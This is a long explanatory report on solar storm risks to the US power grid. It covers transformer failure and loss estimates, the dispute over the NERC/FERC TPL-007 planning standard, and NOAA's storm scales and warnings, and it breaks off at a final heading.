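Here I is the GIC in each of the transformer's three phases, θ is the current at which half of all transformers fail, and β, between 0.25 and 0.5, sets how sharply the risk rises around θ. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If θ is 75 amperes, the chance of failure is at most about 8% at 37.5 amperes, 50% at 75 amperes, and at least 92% at 150 amperes. For old transformers, θ is up to 40% lower.

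The estimate depends heavily on the 75-ampere figure, which is weakly justified. It comes from the North American grid standard, where it is the current at which a utility must check whether a transformer might overheat. Verma and colleagues note that it is not an empirical threshold for failure. A transformer that needs checking may be in no danger. The transformer ages are also partly guesswork, because the model takes them from statistics on distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve local customers.

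To estimate economic loss, the model assigns every person and business to the nearest substation. When a substation fails, the people it serves stop consuming, and the model uses a table of trade between industries to calculate the further loss to suppliers. These indirect losses add about 85% to the direct ones. An alternative method, which traces the shortage to customers instead of suppliers, changed the total in the preprint by only 6%. However, it cut manufacturing's loss from $608 million to $247 million a day and raised the loss in trade and transport from $39 million to $282 million. The total is therefore much more reliable than any claim about which industries would suffer most.

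The published estimate for a 1-in-250-year storm is $1.81 billion a day, of which about $980 million is direct losses. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, gives the estimate for a 1-in-100-year storm as $1.22 billion a day, with 3.5 million people losing power. CNN's report on the paper, quoted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026), rounds the losses from a 1-in-150-year or rarer storm to $1.5–2 billion a day.

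The preprint gave higher figures for the 250-year storm, at $2.04 billion a day and 5.7 million people affected. The cost per affected person is almost the same in both versions, so the reduction must come from a smaller predicted outage rather than new economic assumptions. The change of about 11% is small compared with the gaps between studies, but each version's estimate falls outside the other's 95% confidence interval. The interval around the published figure, $1.65–1.96 billion, covers uncertainty in the model's inputs but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

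### What the model leaves out, and how well it matches May 2024

The model includes only failures that begin with current heating a transformer. It omits voltage collapse and cascading failures, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid. It estimates the cost per day but not when the power would return. Oughton told CNN that outages could last from hours to weeks, depending on the damage and on what spare equipment utilities had.

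For these reasons, Oughton, Bor and colleagues describe their results as generally a lower bound. Those omissions do lower the estimate, but the simultaneous peaks and the 75-ampere threshold probably raise it. The model also leaves out backup generators and any switching that operators might do to protect the grid. Its figures are best read as a rough estimate of one kind of damage, and the true cost of that damage could be lower.

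The researchers tested the model against the Gannon storm, comparing its currents with those that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, measured at its substations. The correlation between calculated and measured current, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.70 at the Bull Run site to 0.02, or almost no relationship, at Gleason. On a stricter test, where 1 is perfect and anything below zero is worse than guessing the average, scores ranged from 0.48 to −15.86. The model did better with slow changes in current, which matter most for heating, than with short peaks, which it tended to underestimate.

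These results support using the model to compare regions more than to judge a particular substation. They test only the currents it predicts, and cannot show whether 75 amperes is the right threshold for failure or whether the economic losses are realistic. The Gannon storm was also much weaker than the storms in the scenarios.

### Using the estimates to make policy

These figures describe different events, so a policymaker should not treat them as a range with the truth somewhere in the middle. Averaging a day's loss from overheated transformers with a year's loss from a ruined grid would produce a number that describes neither. The cost per person is a more useful starting point. At roughly $355 per person per day, a blackout the size of Québec's in 1989, which affected six million people for nine hours, would cost about $0.8 billion in the United States. The same rate can be used to check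 the larger estimates. Allowing for inflation, $1–2 trillion is the cost of a one- to two-month blackout for 130 million people, so the 2008 estimate cannot describe a year without power for all of them, unless a long blackout costs much less per day than a short one.

How much to spend on precautions depends heavily on which estimate is right. If a 1-in-250-year storm caused two weeks of losses at the 2026 rate, the total would be about $25 billion, or an average of $100 million a year. If it caused $1–2 trillion in losses, the average would be $4–8 billion a year. Some precautions would therefore be worth their cost only if the higher estimate is right. Settling the question would take evidence about how transformers fail under GIC and how quickly utilities could replace them, which better economic modelling cannot provide.

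Ordinary solar storms may also do enough damage to justify spending on preparedness, whatever an extreme storm would cost. Schrijver estimates from insurance claims for electrical equipment that they already cost the United States $7–10 billion a year by disturbing the power supply. If losses in the European Union are similar, the combined total over a century would be $1.3–2.1 trillion, about as much as the 2008 estimate for a single catastrophe. The calculation assumes that disturbances caused by the Sun do as much harm as any others. Schrijver admits this still needs testing, but ordinary storms, unlike extreme ones, are frequent enough for researchers to check.

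## How was a binding standard for power grids written?

Companies that run the US high-voltage grid must plan for a geomagnetic storm of a size expected about once in 100 years, and must fix their system if the planning shows that such a storm would bring it down. The US government ordered this rule in May 2013, and its last requirements took effect in January 2024. Its drafters had to choose a figure for the storm's strength while experts still disagreed about it, and some of those experts think the figure is far too low.

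### Who writes the rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-based body, drafts the rules for the US grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, has the final say over them. FERC certified NERC for this role under the Federal Power Act. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, and can approve the result or send it back. An approved standard is binding, and either organisation can enforce it.

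Inside NERC, a team of specialists drafts the standard, members vote on it, and a board of trustees adopts it. Utilities have strong influence over this process. Most of the voters represent electric utilities, and so do most of the people who elect the trustees, according to *Testimony of the Foundation for Resilient Societies* (Popik, 2016). Thomas Popik chairs the foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger grid protection and has been the most persistent critic of the solar storm standard.

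### From the first order to the current standard

In Order 779 of May 2013, FERC pointed out that a geomagnetic storm could have severe and widespread effects on the grid and that no standard dealt with them. It gave NERC six months to submit a standard on operating procedures and 18 months to submit one on planning. The planning standard had to include a benchmark event, a hypothetical storm against which utilities would test their systems. FERC let NERC decide how strong that storm should be.

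The operating standard, EOP-010-1, was the easier of the two. It requires grid operators to have procedures ready for a geomagnetic storm. FERC approved it in Order 797, *Reliability Standard for Geomagnetic Disturbance Operations* (June 2014). The planning standard, TPL-007, has been through four versions.

| Date | Step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | FERC issues Order 779 | NERC must write two standards |
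| June 2014 | FERC approves EOP-010-1 | Operators must have storm procedures |
| January 2015 | NERC submits TPL-007-1 | Proposes a benchmark of 8 V/km |
| September 2016 | FERC approves TPL-007-1 in Order 830 | NERC must also deal with local peaks, set deadlines and collect data |
| November 2018 | FERC approves TPL-007-2 in Order 851 | Adds a supplementary event of 12 V/km |
| February 2019 | NERC adopts TPL-007-3 | Adds an option for Canada |
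| March 2020 | FERC approves TPL-007-4 | Makes repairs compulsory for the supplementary event too |
| January 2024 | Last requirements of TPL-007-4 take effect | The whole standard applies |

TPL-007-4 was still the current version of the standard in 2026. In April, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, was preparing to collect data for its next assessment under the standard (PJM, *TPL-007-4*, 2026). In May, FERC moved to extend the standard's reporting requirements without changing them (PolicyRisk, *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension*, 2026).

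### Calculating the benchmark event

NERC's drafting team used magnetometer readings taken in northern Europe between 1993 and 2013 to calculate the geoelectric fields that the same magnetic disturbances would have induced in the rock of Québec, which conducts electricity poorly and is relatively well understood. The team then sorted the stations into four groups, each covering a square about 500 km wide, and averaged the field across each square. It extrapolated from these averages to estimate the strongest field expected in 100 years at about 8 V/km, according to Order 830, FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016).

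That figure applies to a place with Québec's rock at a geomagnetic latitude of 60°, which is measured from Earth's magnetic poles instead of its geographic ones. For anywhere else, planners multiply it by two scaling factors:

E = 8 × α × β

Here E is the peak field in V/km, α adjusts for latitude and β for the ground. The text of TPL-007-4, NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, gives the latitude factor as

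α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L)

where L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees. The factor cannot go above 1 or below 0.1. It is 1 at 60°, about 0.3 at 50° and 0.1 at 40°, so the assumed storm weakens quickly towards the equator. The ground factor comes from a table of regions and runs from 0.21, where the rock conducts well, to 1.17, where it conducts even worse than Québec's.

The northern tip of Maine lies at a geomagnetic latitude of about 57°, where α is 0.7, and the table gives New England a β of 0.81. The benchmark there is therefore 8 × 0.7 × 0.81, or about 4.5 V/km. The utility Central Maine Power calculated 4.53 V/km for that point. In Miami, where α is 0.1 and β is 0.76, the benchmark is only 0.6 V/km.

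How hot a transformer gets depends on how long the current flows as well as how strong it is, so the standard includes a record of how the field changes over time as well as its peak value. The record comes from the observatory in Ottawa, which measured the magnetic field every ten seconds during the March 1989 storm. NERC scaled it up until the calculated geoelectric field peaked at 8 V/km.

### What utilities have to do

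At least once every five years, planners must simulate the benchmark event on a computer model of their grid, at times of high and low demand. They calculate the GIC in each large transformer with a grounded high-voltage winding, and assume that harmonics have knocked out some of the equipment that supports the voltage, as happened in Québec. The grid passes if it avoids voltage collapse, cascading failures and an uncontrolled break-up into separate parts, even if utilities have to deliberately cut off power to some customers to prevent them.

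A separate check covers individual transformers. If the model predicts a current of 75 amperes or more in each phase of a transformer, its owner has 24 months to study whether it would overheat. The study must describe any actions the owner suggests, but the standard does not require the owner to replace or protect a transformer that would overheat.

If the simulation shows that the grid as a whole would fail the test, the utility must write a corrective plan within a year. Once the plan is written, the utility has two years to make changes that need no new hardware and four years to install any hardware. It must ask for an extension if it needs longer for reasons beyond its control. Permitted remedies include new equipment, operating procedures and reducing demand.

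Planners have to repeat the exercise for a supplementary event, which represents a local peak inside a larger storm. Its reference value is 12 V/km, and the peak extends about 100 km from north to south and farther from east to west. The extra surge in the magnetic field lasts two to five minutes. Planners may apply the stronger field to their whole area or to part of it, with the ordinary benchmark elsewhere.

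| | Benchmark event | Supplementary event |
|---|---|---|
| Reference field | 8 V/km | 12 V/km |
| What it represents | Average over a square about 500 km wide | Local peak |
| Field in northern Maine | 4.5 V/km | 6.5 V/km |
| Current that triggers a heating study | 75 amperes per phase | 85 amperes per phase |
| Corrective plan if the grid fails | Compulsory | Compulsory |

### Was the benchmark too low?

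In February 2016, while FERC was deciding whether to approve the first version, Popik argued that NERC had chosen a benchmark so low that nearly every utility could meet it without installing anything. He predicted that the standard would produce "paper studies" showing that no protection was needed. Two early studies supported his prediction. Central Maine Power found that one of its fourteen high-voltage transformers might need protection, and PJM found that two of about 560 might.

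One of Popik's complaints was that NERC had based a North American standard on 21 years of European measurements, during which he said no major storms occurred. He compared this to setting the height of levees in New Orleans from wind readings in Madrid. He overstated how quiet the period was, since it includes the storms of October 2003, which blacked out part of southern Sweden. But the data leave out the storm of March 1989 and the fastest magnetic change that Roodman could find outside the far north, which occurred in Sweden in 1982. Omissions like these can alter an estimate of a once-in-a-century storm when it is based on only 21 years of data.

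NERC's use of averages was just as controversial. Popik objected that nobody would set a building code for hurricanes by averaging out the strongest gusts. NERC replied that the standard was meant to prevent collapse across a wide area, which depends on the field over hundreds of kilometres. The strongest peaks cover only small areas, so assuming them everywhere would mean planning for a storm that could not happen. According to FERC, NERC calculated that local peaks would affect relatively few transformers.

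Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested how much difference the averaging made by analysing the same European data station by station. They estimated 100-year peaks between 8.4 and 16.6 V/km, with a mean of 13.2 V/km. The estimates for all eight stations were higher than NERC's figure. The researchers also doubted the latitude factors, which NERC had based on 12 storms. They examined 122 storms and found that, for the nine most severe, the factors were too low by up to two or three times at some latitudes. They recommended doubling the factors at middle latitudes until a better model was available. Popik cited this work as proof that NERC's methods were wrong, but Scott Backhaus, one of the researchers, advised FERC to adopt NERC's analysis for now and refine it later.

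Some critics wanted a benchmark of 20 V/km, a value cited in an earlier NERC report. That number came from a 2012 paper whose authors had extended the data by eye, and the Los Alamos results suggested that it might be too high. Others wanted utilities to plan for a repeat of the Carrington event. Roodman told FERC that 8 V/km was suitably cautious, except perhaps in the far south, and that some of the more alarming estimates rested on misreadings of past storms. Roodman was more worried that NERC had assumed a uniform field. In real storms, the field has hot spots and its direction varies from place to place, so Roodman recommended that utilities simulate a much larger set of storms.

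The ground factors have a similar weakness. The USGS, whose models NERC had used, told FERC that using one rock profile to represent a large region was a "gross simplification". Two towns in New England have the same β even if a storm would induce very different fields beneath them.

### The 75-ampere threshold

The critics also objected to the level of current that triggers a heating study. According to Popik, NERC's draft originally set it at 15 amperes and failed to win enough votes. The team raised the threshold to 75 amperes, and the standard easily passed the next ballot. Popik added that utilities had tested only three of the thousands of transformer designs in use, and had avoided realistic storm conditions for fear of damaging the equipment.

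NERC defended the threshold by calculating how hot the metal inside a transformer would get. It first calculated a peak temperature of 150 °C at 75 amperes. In 2016 it found a mistake in one of its graphs and corrected the figure to 172 °C. That was still below the 200 °C limit in the engineering standard it was using, so it did not change the threshold.

The Salem nuclear plant is a difficult case for NERC. A transformer overheated there in March 1989, and according to Popik, another failed during a smaller storm that September. Yet PJM's study found that neither location would need a heating study under the benchmark event. Either the benchmark produces too little current at Salem, or some transformers can fail below the 75-ampere threshold for a heating study. The engineer Trevor Gaunt argued for the second explanation, citing the South African failures of 2003, and recommended a threshold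 of 15 amperes. FERC judged that evidence inconclusive, quoting Gaunt's admission that the currents had to be calculated without an exact model of the power system or certain knowledge of the ground's conductivity. It kept the 75-ampere threshold and told NERC to study it further.

### What FERC changed

FERC approved the standard in September 2016 because it considered an imperfect rule better than none, but it agreed with several of the criticisms. NERC had defended its averaging by citing a 2015 paper, written partly by members of the drafting team, that called the choice of 500 km "subjective". FERC therefore ordered NERC to revise the benchmark so that it no longer depended on averages alone. It did not choose a new number. It also rejected the argument that better data would have produced a higher benchmark, because the critics had only speculated about what such data would show.

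FERC also imposed the deadlines of one, two and four years for corrective plans, which NERC's proposed standard had lacked. It ordered NERC to research the averaging, the latitude factors, the ground models and transformer heating. It also required NERC to collect measurements of GIC and the magnetic field going back to May 2013 and to make them available. Industry groups warned that an attacker could combine this information with other data to work out how the grid was operating. FERC was not persuaded, because the groups had not explained what the other data might be. In 2017, it turned down requests to reconsider the order.

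NERC responded with the 12 V/km supplementary event, but required utilities only to consider what they might do if their grid failed the test. It argued that compulsory repairs would be premature because the event was based on few observations, and that many planners would apply 12 V/km everywhere out of caution, in effect replacing the benchmark. FERC answered in Order 851, *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), that the size of the squares in the original benchmark was also uncertain, and that planners could apply the stronger field to only part of their area. It saw no reason to require utilities to look for weaknesses without also requiring them to fix the ones they found.

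In Order 851, FERC also required utilities to get approval before extending a deadline. NERC's draft had let a utility extend its own deadline when circumstances beyond its control caused a delay, with officials checking the reasons afterwards. FERC objected that by then the grid would already have gone unprotected for longer. Both changes are in TPL-007-4. FERC again refused to lower the heating threshold to 15 amperes, saying that the Foundation for Resilient Societies had offered no new evidence.

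### Comparing 8 V/km with newer estimates

More recent figures look alarming beside the benchmark. Oughton, Bor and colleagues modeled fields at individual survey sites and estimated peaks of about 25 V/km for a 100-year storm. During the much weaker Gannon storm of May 2024, fields at isolated points came close to 12 V/km.

The 8 V/km benchmark is an average over a large square with one type of rock. The 25 V/km figure is a maximum, taken from the places where the local rock strengthens the field most. The highest value among many sites will always be above the regional average, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the benchmark is three times too low.

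The difference matters because the voltage on a power line depends on the field along its whole length, so a regional average can be adequate for a long line but far too low for a short one inside a hot spot. Suppose that a 300 km line crosses a hot spot of 25 V/km for 30 km, and that the field along the rest is 5 V/km in the same direction. The total is 750 V plus 1,350 V, or 2,100 V. The benchmark's uniform field of 8 V/km would produce 2,400 V, so it would be the harsher test for this line. For a 30 km line entirely inside the hot spot, the benchmark would give 240 V, but the actual voltage would be 750 V.

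The supplementary event is a fairer comparison because it is meant to represent local peaks, and the newer figures are a more serious challenge to it. Elvidge and Themens estimate that storms like Gannon occur more often than once a century. If one of them can produce nearly 12 V/km at isolated points, a 100-year storm could probably exceed that. The scaling factors also reduce the supplementary event's 12 V/km in most places, for example to 6.5 V/km in northern Maine, whereas the newer figures are estimates for actual sites and need no scaling.

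It is less clear how much harm a brief local peak would do. NERC points out that the hottest parts of a transformer take tens of minutes to respond to a change in current, so a peak lasting a few minutes adds little heat. Protective equipment can respond much faster, as it did in Québec in 1989. A short peak could therefore start a blackout even if it did almost no harm to local transformers.

### What have utilities installed?

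The standard has led to a lot of analysis, but it is hard to find out how much equipment has been installed as a result. The main hardware remedy is a neutral blocking device, which sits between a transformer and the ground and stops GIC from flowing between them. Popik put the cost at about $350,000 per installation and estimated that at most 2,500 locations needed one. That comes to $875 million, or 58 cents a year for each electricity customer over ten years. According to Popik, the United States had only one such device in early 2016.

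There appears to be no public count of the devices installed since then, or of the corrective plans that utilities have written. The closest substitute is a report that FERC ordered on requests for more time. In December 2024, NERC's *Informational Filing of North American Electric Reliability Corporation* reported no such requests. Utilities may have been finishing their repairs on time, or few of them may have found anything to repair. It was also too early to tell, because a utility that completed its plan in January 2024, when the last requirements took effect, would have until January 2026 to change its procedures and until January 2028 to install hardware.

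After the Gannon storm, two employees of ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, wrote that audits and spot checks did not often cover the rules (Rettig and Fewless, in *Preparing for geomagnetic storms*). That may have changed, since NERC and its regional bodies made TPL-007-4 a focus of their monitoring in 2025 (Huey, in *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*).

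Campaigners returned to FERC in 2026, when the Center for Security Policy and the Secure the Grid Coalition asked it to let utilities charge customers for protection against fields of 85 V/km, more than ten times the benchmark. The coalition's *Instructions for filing an Intervention Comment* (2026) calls this the international standard and mentions attacks as well as solar storms. FERC had already agreed that utilities could recover the reasonable cost of complying with TPL-007, but that agreement does not cover protection beyond the standard. RTO Insider's *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint* (2026) reports that NERC asked FERC to reject the complaint and said its existing standards were sufficient.

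### Should the industry draft its own rules?

The dispute over solar storms is part of a wider argument about NERC. In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), the legal scholars Joshua Macey, Shelley Welton and Hannah Wiseman argue that self-regulation may have made sense when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the electricity system. The industry is now much more varied, and they doubt that an organisation built around established companies will change the rules quickly enough to keep up with the grid. They favour more direct government oversight.

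Popik argues that utilities have a reason to vote for a standard they can easily meet. A demanding standard would expose weaknesses, and a utility that knew about them and did nothing might be liable for negligence after a blackout. FERC denied that compliance would protect anyone from ordinary legal liability, but the incentive remains, because a company that has met a federal standard can still defend itself more easily. If Popik's account of the vote on the 15-ampere threshold is right, it is the clearest sign in this case that the voters' interests affected the text. Even then, the vote would not prove that 75 amperes is wrong, because utilities might have had sound technical reasons for thinking 15 too strict.

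The main argument for letting the industry draft the rules is that it knows the equipment. Utilities hold the details of their transformers and networks, and a government agency would have to get that information from them anyway. Engineers who will have to apply a standard are also likely to notice requirements that cannot work. For example, FERC proposed making utilities install magnetometers, but dropped the idea after they explained that many of them lacked the skill to place and run the instruments properly. It instead required them to obtain the data in any way they could. Another advantage is that NERC's standards can also apply in Canada, where FERC has no authority but the grid is connected to that of the United States.

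Government review made this standard considerably stronger. The standard includes the supplementary event, the deadlines and the compulsory repairs for local peaks because FERC insisted on them, in the last case over NERC's objections. But review was slow. In September 2016 FERC asked for a benchmark that took account of local peaks, and utilities did not have a complete set of obligations based on one until January 2024.

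FERC was also much better at correcting the procedure than the numbers. It could see that a plan without a deadline might never be carried out. To overrule NERC on the 8 V/km benchmark or the 75-ampere threshold, it would have needed evidence that outsiders mostly could not supply. Popik had asked NERC's trustees to require utilities to hand over their storm measurements, and they refused. The foundation then appealed within NERC, where the panel ruled that appeals could address only procedure, not a standard's technical content. FERC agreed, and dismissed as speculation the claim that better data would give a higher benchmark. Its order to collect and release the measurements may matter more than any of its other changes, because it gives critics a way to test the numbers before the next revision.

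## How are storms graded and forecast, and what can be done with the warning?

The US weather agency NOAA grades solar storms on three scales it introduced in 1999. Grid operators, airlines and armed forces in many countries have since written the levels into their procedures, so a change of one level can lead an airline to reroute a flight or a grid company to call in staff. The levels are simple and familiar, but they are a poor guide to what a storm will do in a particular place, and forecasters cannot predict them precisely.

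### Three scales, five levels each

NOAA grades geomagnetic storms on the G-scale, solar radiation storms on the S-scale and radio blackouts on the R-scale. It modelled all three on the five-level scale for hurricanes. For each level, it publishes a physical measure, a list of possible effects and the average number of events in an 11-year solar cycle.

The S-scale grades storms by the number of energetic protons that reach a weather satellite, and each level requires ten times as many as the one below. An S1 storm, which happens about 50 times per cycle, slightly disturbs radio near the poles. An S5 storm, expected less than once per cycle, could leave satellites useless. The R-scale grades solar flares by their X-rays. At R1, high-frequency (HF) radio, which ships and aircraft use over long distances, may weaken on the sunlit side of Earth. At R5, it fails across the whole sunlit side for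 hours.

The G-scale uses the Kp index. Thirteen observatories, mostly at middle latitudes, record how much the magnetic field fluctuates in each three-hour period compared with a quiet day. Averaging their readings gives a single number for the whole planet, from 0 to 9.

| Level | Kp | Possible effects on power grids | Average number per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, minor | 5 | Weak fluctuations | 1,700 |
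| G2, moderate | 6 | Voltage alarms at high latitudes; transformer damage if the storm is long | 600 |
| G3, strong | 7 | Voltage needs correcting; some protective devices give false alarms | 200 |
| G4, severe | 8, up to just below 9 | Widespread voltage problems; some protective devices wrongly disconnect important equipment | 100 |
| G5, extreme | 9 | Some grids may collapse; transformers may suffer damage | 4 |

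The scale lists possible effects and long-run average frequencies. At an average of four per solar cycle, about seven G5 storms would be expected in twenty years, but none occurred between October 2003 and the Gannon storm of May 2024.

### Who uses the scales?

In 2024, a team at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, reviewed the scales for NOAA. The team heard from nearly 500 people in more than 170 interviews, meetings, survey responses and public comments. Its report, *Revisions to NOAA's Space Weather Scales* (Pechkis, Ross and colleagues, 2025), found that about 60% of the people the team interviewed or met in groups used the scales. The G-scale was used by 75%, the S-scale by 50% and the R-scale by 46%, presumably counting only people who used at least one scale. The team mostly approached people it knew or whom others had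 suggested, and it could not reach the rail, farming or drilling industries, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

Some users act directly on the levels. Airlines, for example, have procedures for flights over the poles, and power companies may postpone maintenance. Others use the levels to brief managers, decide when to look at more detailed data, or work out why a system is malfunctioning. Many people, especially outside the United States, valued having a common language for storms.

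The scales' labels can mislead or alarm people, however. Users often assume that R stands for radiation, when it stands for radio. Newsroom America's *NOAA: Strong Geomagnetic Storm Hit Earth as Solar Radiation Storms Persist* still made this mistake in October 2026, describing a week of R1 and R2 radio blackouts as radiation storms. Airlines dislike the label "severe" for a radiation storm because passengers do not know what it means for them. Bill Murtagh, who helped create the scales and now coordinates programmes at NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center, says in Space.com's *'A lot has changed'* that people might wonder whether passengers will get off the plane with radiation sickness.

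### A scale that runs out at the top

The G-scale cannot separate a very strong storm from a catastrophic one because it is based on the Kp index, which stops at 9. One participant in the review estimated that G5 starts when the magnetic field changes by roughly 250 to 350 nT per minute and also covers changes beyond 6,000. The Gannon storm was near the bottom of that range, at about 280 nT per minute, while a Carrington-class storm would fall between 1,000 and 6,000, yet both count as "extreme" on the G-scale. Another participant said this leads the media and officials to exaggerate the weaker storms at a given level and underestimate the strongest.

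Kp is also slow because each value covers a fixed three-hour period. A storm can change greatly within minutes, and a grid can collapse just as quickly, as Québec's did in 1989.

Many participants wanted NOAA to replace Kp with a newer index called Hpo, which scientists at the German Research Centre for Geosciences maintain. It behaves much like Kp, but it comes out every 30 or 60 minutes and has no upper limit, so NOAA could add levels above G5. One participant suggested ending G5 at 1,000 nT per minute and starting a new level with every further 1,000, so that a storm of 3,500 nT per minute would be a G8. Others wanted to keep five levels because the public knows them from hurricanes and tornadoes. Pechkis and colleagues found little evidence that five levels work better than any other number, and point out that a 12-level tsunami scale was preferred to a 6-level one partly because it was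 less likely to run out of levels for the largest tsunamis.

Forecasters, however, wanted fewer levels. They can measure a storm accurately once it has arrived, but they cannot tell days in advance whether it will be a G2 or a G3. One said the scales imply "a certain level of precision and certainty that we just don't have." Most forecasters were more comfortable with three levels, and some would rather predict only whether there will be a storm. NOAA could meet both requests by using one set of levels for storms in progress and a coarser set for forecasts, and the review suggests that it consider both changes.

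### A global number for local effects

Even a global index with no upper limit would not show how a storm is affecting a particular grid. One power company outside the United States gave the reviewers the largest GIC it had measured in each of five storms. Three G3 storms produced between 12 and 20 amperes, but a G4 storm in March 2024 produced only 9. The Gannon storm, a G5, produced 36, well below the 100 amperes at which the company becomes concerned. Five storms on one network are too few to establish how G-levels relate to GIC, but they show that a storm with a higher G-level can produce a smaller current.

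Local information was therefore one of the most common requests. Canada already publishes a regional K index for seven zones, and Australia has one for the whole country. Many people in the power industry wanted a scale for the geoelectric field because it drives GIC. One proposed scale has ten levels, from E1 at 0.01 V/km to E10 at 10 to 20 V/km. The 8 V/km in the North American grid standard would be an E9.

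NOAA already makes maps of the geoelectric field, using a model it developed with the USGS, but many who asked for such a scale did not know this. The maps show current conditions, not forecasts. An operator can use them to estimate the GIC in its own lines during a storm, which it cannot do from a G-level.

Aviation has a different problem with the S-scale, which counts protons with energies of at least 10 million electronvolts (MeV). Protons generally need about 500 MeV to get through the atmosphere and into an aircraft, so a storm can reach a high level on the S-scale without posing much danger to passengers. Some participants proposed measuring protons at several energies, or creating a separate aviation scale giving the radiation dose at a particular height and place.

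### Should a scale measure the storm or the damage?

Many users would prefer storm levels that describe consequences. A grid operator needs to know how disturbed Earth's magnetic field is only if it affects the operator's work. But most of the space weather experts in the review wanted to keep grading the storm itself, and Pechkis and colleagues agreed.

The experts' main reason was that too little is known about the damage. Companies, especially in the United States, are reluctant to report malfunctions in case the details help their competitors. There is no standard way to collect such reports, so researchers cannot reliably match a given level of storm to its effects. Grids also differ in the rock beneath them, their equipment and their protection, and operators keep improving them. A damage scale would have to change every time a large utility installed better relays, and the same storm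 would have a different grade in each country.

These are good reasons to keep the physical scale, but its list of effects is still too vague. Some users wrongly expect every effect to occur whenever a storm reaches that level. When nothing happens, they become less inclined to respond, which the review calls "reaction fatigue". One suggested remedy is to keep the measurements and rewrite the effects as advice for each industry. The UK's Met Office already does something similar with colour-coded charts that show which radio frequencies and navigation services a storm is likely to disrupt.

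### What has NOAA changed?

The review sorted its options by how long they would take.

| Problem | Suggested change | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| "Extreme" covers storms with few effects | New labels, or a note such as "low G5" | 1–3 years |
| Kp stops at 9 and covers three hours | Use Hpo and add higher levels | 3–5 years |
| Forecast levels are too precise | Use fewer levels and explain the uncertainty | 3–5 years |
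| A global index hides local differences | Add regional indices | 3–5 years |
| The S-scale counts protons too weak to reach aircraft | Count protons at several energies | 5–10 years |
| Data on damage are scarce | Collect reports from operators | 5–10 years |

Murtagh told Space.com in early 2025 that some changes were possible within a year or two, while others might take a decade. According to *Space weather scales are outdated and confusing*, NOAA was then choosing among the options and would have to warn users before introducing anything new. Advance warning is sensible because a new threshold could trigger the wrong step in an airline's or utility's procedures. IDA published a summary of the review in June 2025.

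None of the main changes appears to have taken effect by late 2026. A message that NOAA sent in April, reproduced in Poollicht.be's *NOAA SWPC Alerts, Watches and Warnings* (2026), still used the K index and the label "G1 - Minor". In October, NOAA was still calling a G3 storm "strong". In November, the menu of NOAA's *Alerts, Watches and Warnings* page listed the planetary K index but no Hpo product. It also listed separate pages for aviation, electric power, emergency management and other users, which partly meet the demand for specialised information. NOAA is slow but not late, because even new labels, which were among the quickest options, were estimated to take up to three years.

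### Watches, warnings and alerts

NOAA sends out three kinds of message about a geomagnetic storm, and each relies on different evidence.

| Message | Meaning | Usual timing | Main evidence | Top category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A storm is possible | 1–3 days ahead | Images of a CME leaving the Sun | G4 or greater |
| Warning | A storm is imminent or likely | Often about half an hour ahead | Solar wind measured near Earth | G3 or greater |
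| Alert | The storm has reached a stated level | During the storm | Magnetometers on the ground | G5 |

NOAA issues only warnings and alerts for radiation storms, and only alerts for radio blackouts, because the flare X-rays that cause them travel at the speed of light. However, it publishes the probability of both over the next three days.

A watch begins with images from a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks out the Sun's bright disc so that forecasters can see the faint cloud around it. The images show how fast a CME is moving, how wide it is and where it came from. Forecasters put these figures into a computer model, but the model predicts only when the cloud will arrive, so they judge the storm's strength from experience of similar eruptions.

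The images do not show the direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud, which largely determines whether a CME does any harm. Forecasters learn the direction only when the cloud reaches a spacecraft at L1, a point 1.5 million km from Earth toward the Sun. By then the cloud has covered 99% of the distance to Earth. The readings can still change as the rest of the cloud passes the spacecraft, because the field's direction can vary within the cloud.

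The remaining time is the distance divided by the speed:

t = 1,500,000 km / v

Solar wind at an ordinary speed of 400 km per second takes about an hour to get from L1 to Earth. At 800 km per second it takes 31 minutes. The Carrington storm began 17.6 hours after the flare, which implies an average speed of almost 2,400 km per second from the Sun to Earth. At that speed, the cloud would get from L1 to Earth in under 11 minutes, so the most severe storms are likely to give the shortest warning.

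In practice, forecasters may have even less time. On 2 January 2026, NOAA issued a G2 warning at 20:28 UTC for a period starting at 20:30, according to SpaceWeatherLive (2026), a website that republishes NOAA's messages. NOAA had warned at 19:44 of weaker activity, below the bottom of the G-scale, but anyone who waited for the G2 warning had two minutes before the period began. The April 2026 alert came even later relative to the activity it described. NOAA sent it at 23:59, when Kp reached 5 in the last minute of a three-hour period.

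### How good were recent forecasts?

NOAA issued a G4 watch on 9 May 2024, its first since 2005, and the Gannon storm began about a day later and reached G5. Since the top category for a watch is "G4 or greater", the forecast was correct, but it would have been equally correct for a repeat of the Carrington event. The Met Office gave a more informative forecast of a "low" G5, to distinguish the storm from the worst case, and that turned out to be a good description.

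In November 2025, NOAA issued a G4 watch for the 12th, and the storm reached G4. These two successes are little evidence of forecasting skill in general, because measuring that would also require counting false alarms and storms that arrived without a watch. Pechkis and colleagues say that uncertainty in the model and the forecasters' reliance on judgement limit NOAA's ability to predict individual storms.

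The same days in November also brought a radiation hazard that a geomagnetic storm forecast does not cover. On 11 November, a flare led to the largest ground-level enhancement in almost 20 years, a burst of particles energetic enough for instruments on the ground to detect. *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost* (Lee, 2026) reports that British and Dutch researchers quickly sent up weather balloons to measure it, and that radiation on one transatlantic flight rose by 43%. A watch for the approaching CME could not have helped that flight, because such particles travel far faster than a CME, and NOAA has no watch for radiation storms.

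### Getting more out of the last hour

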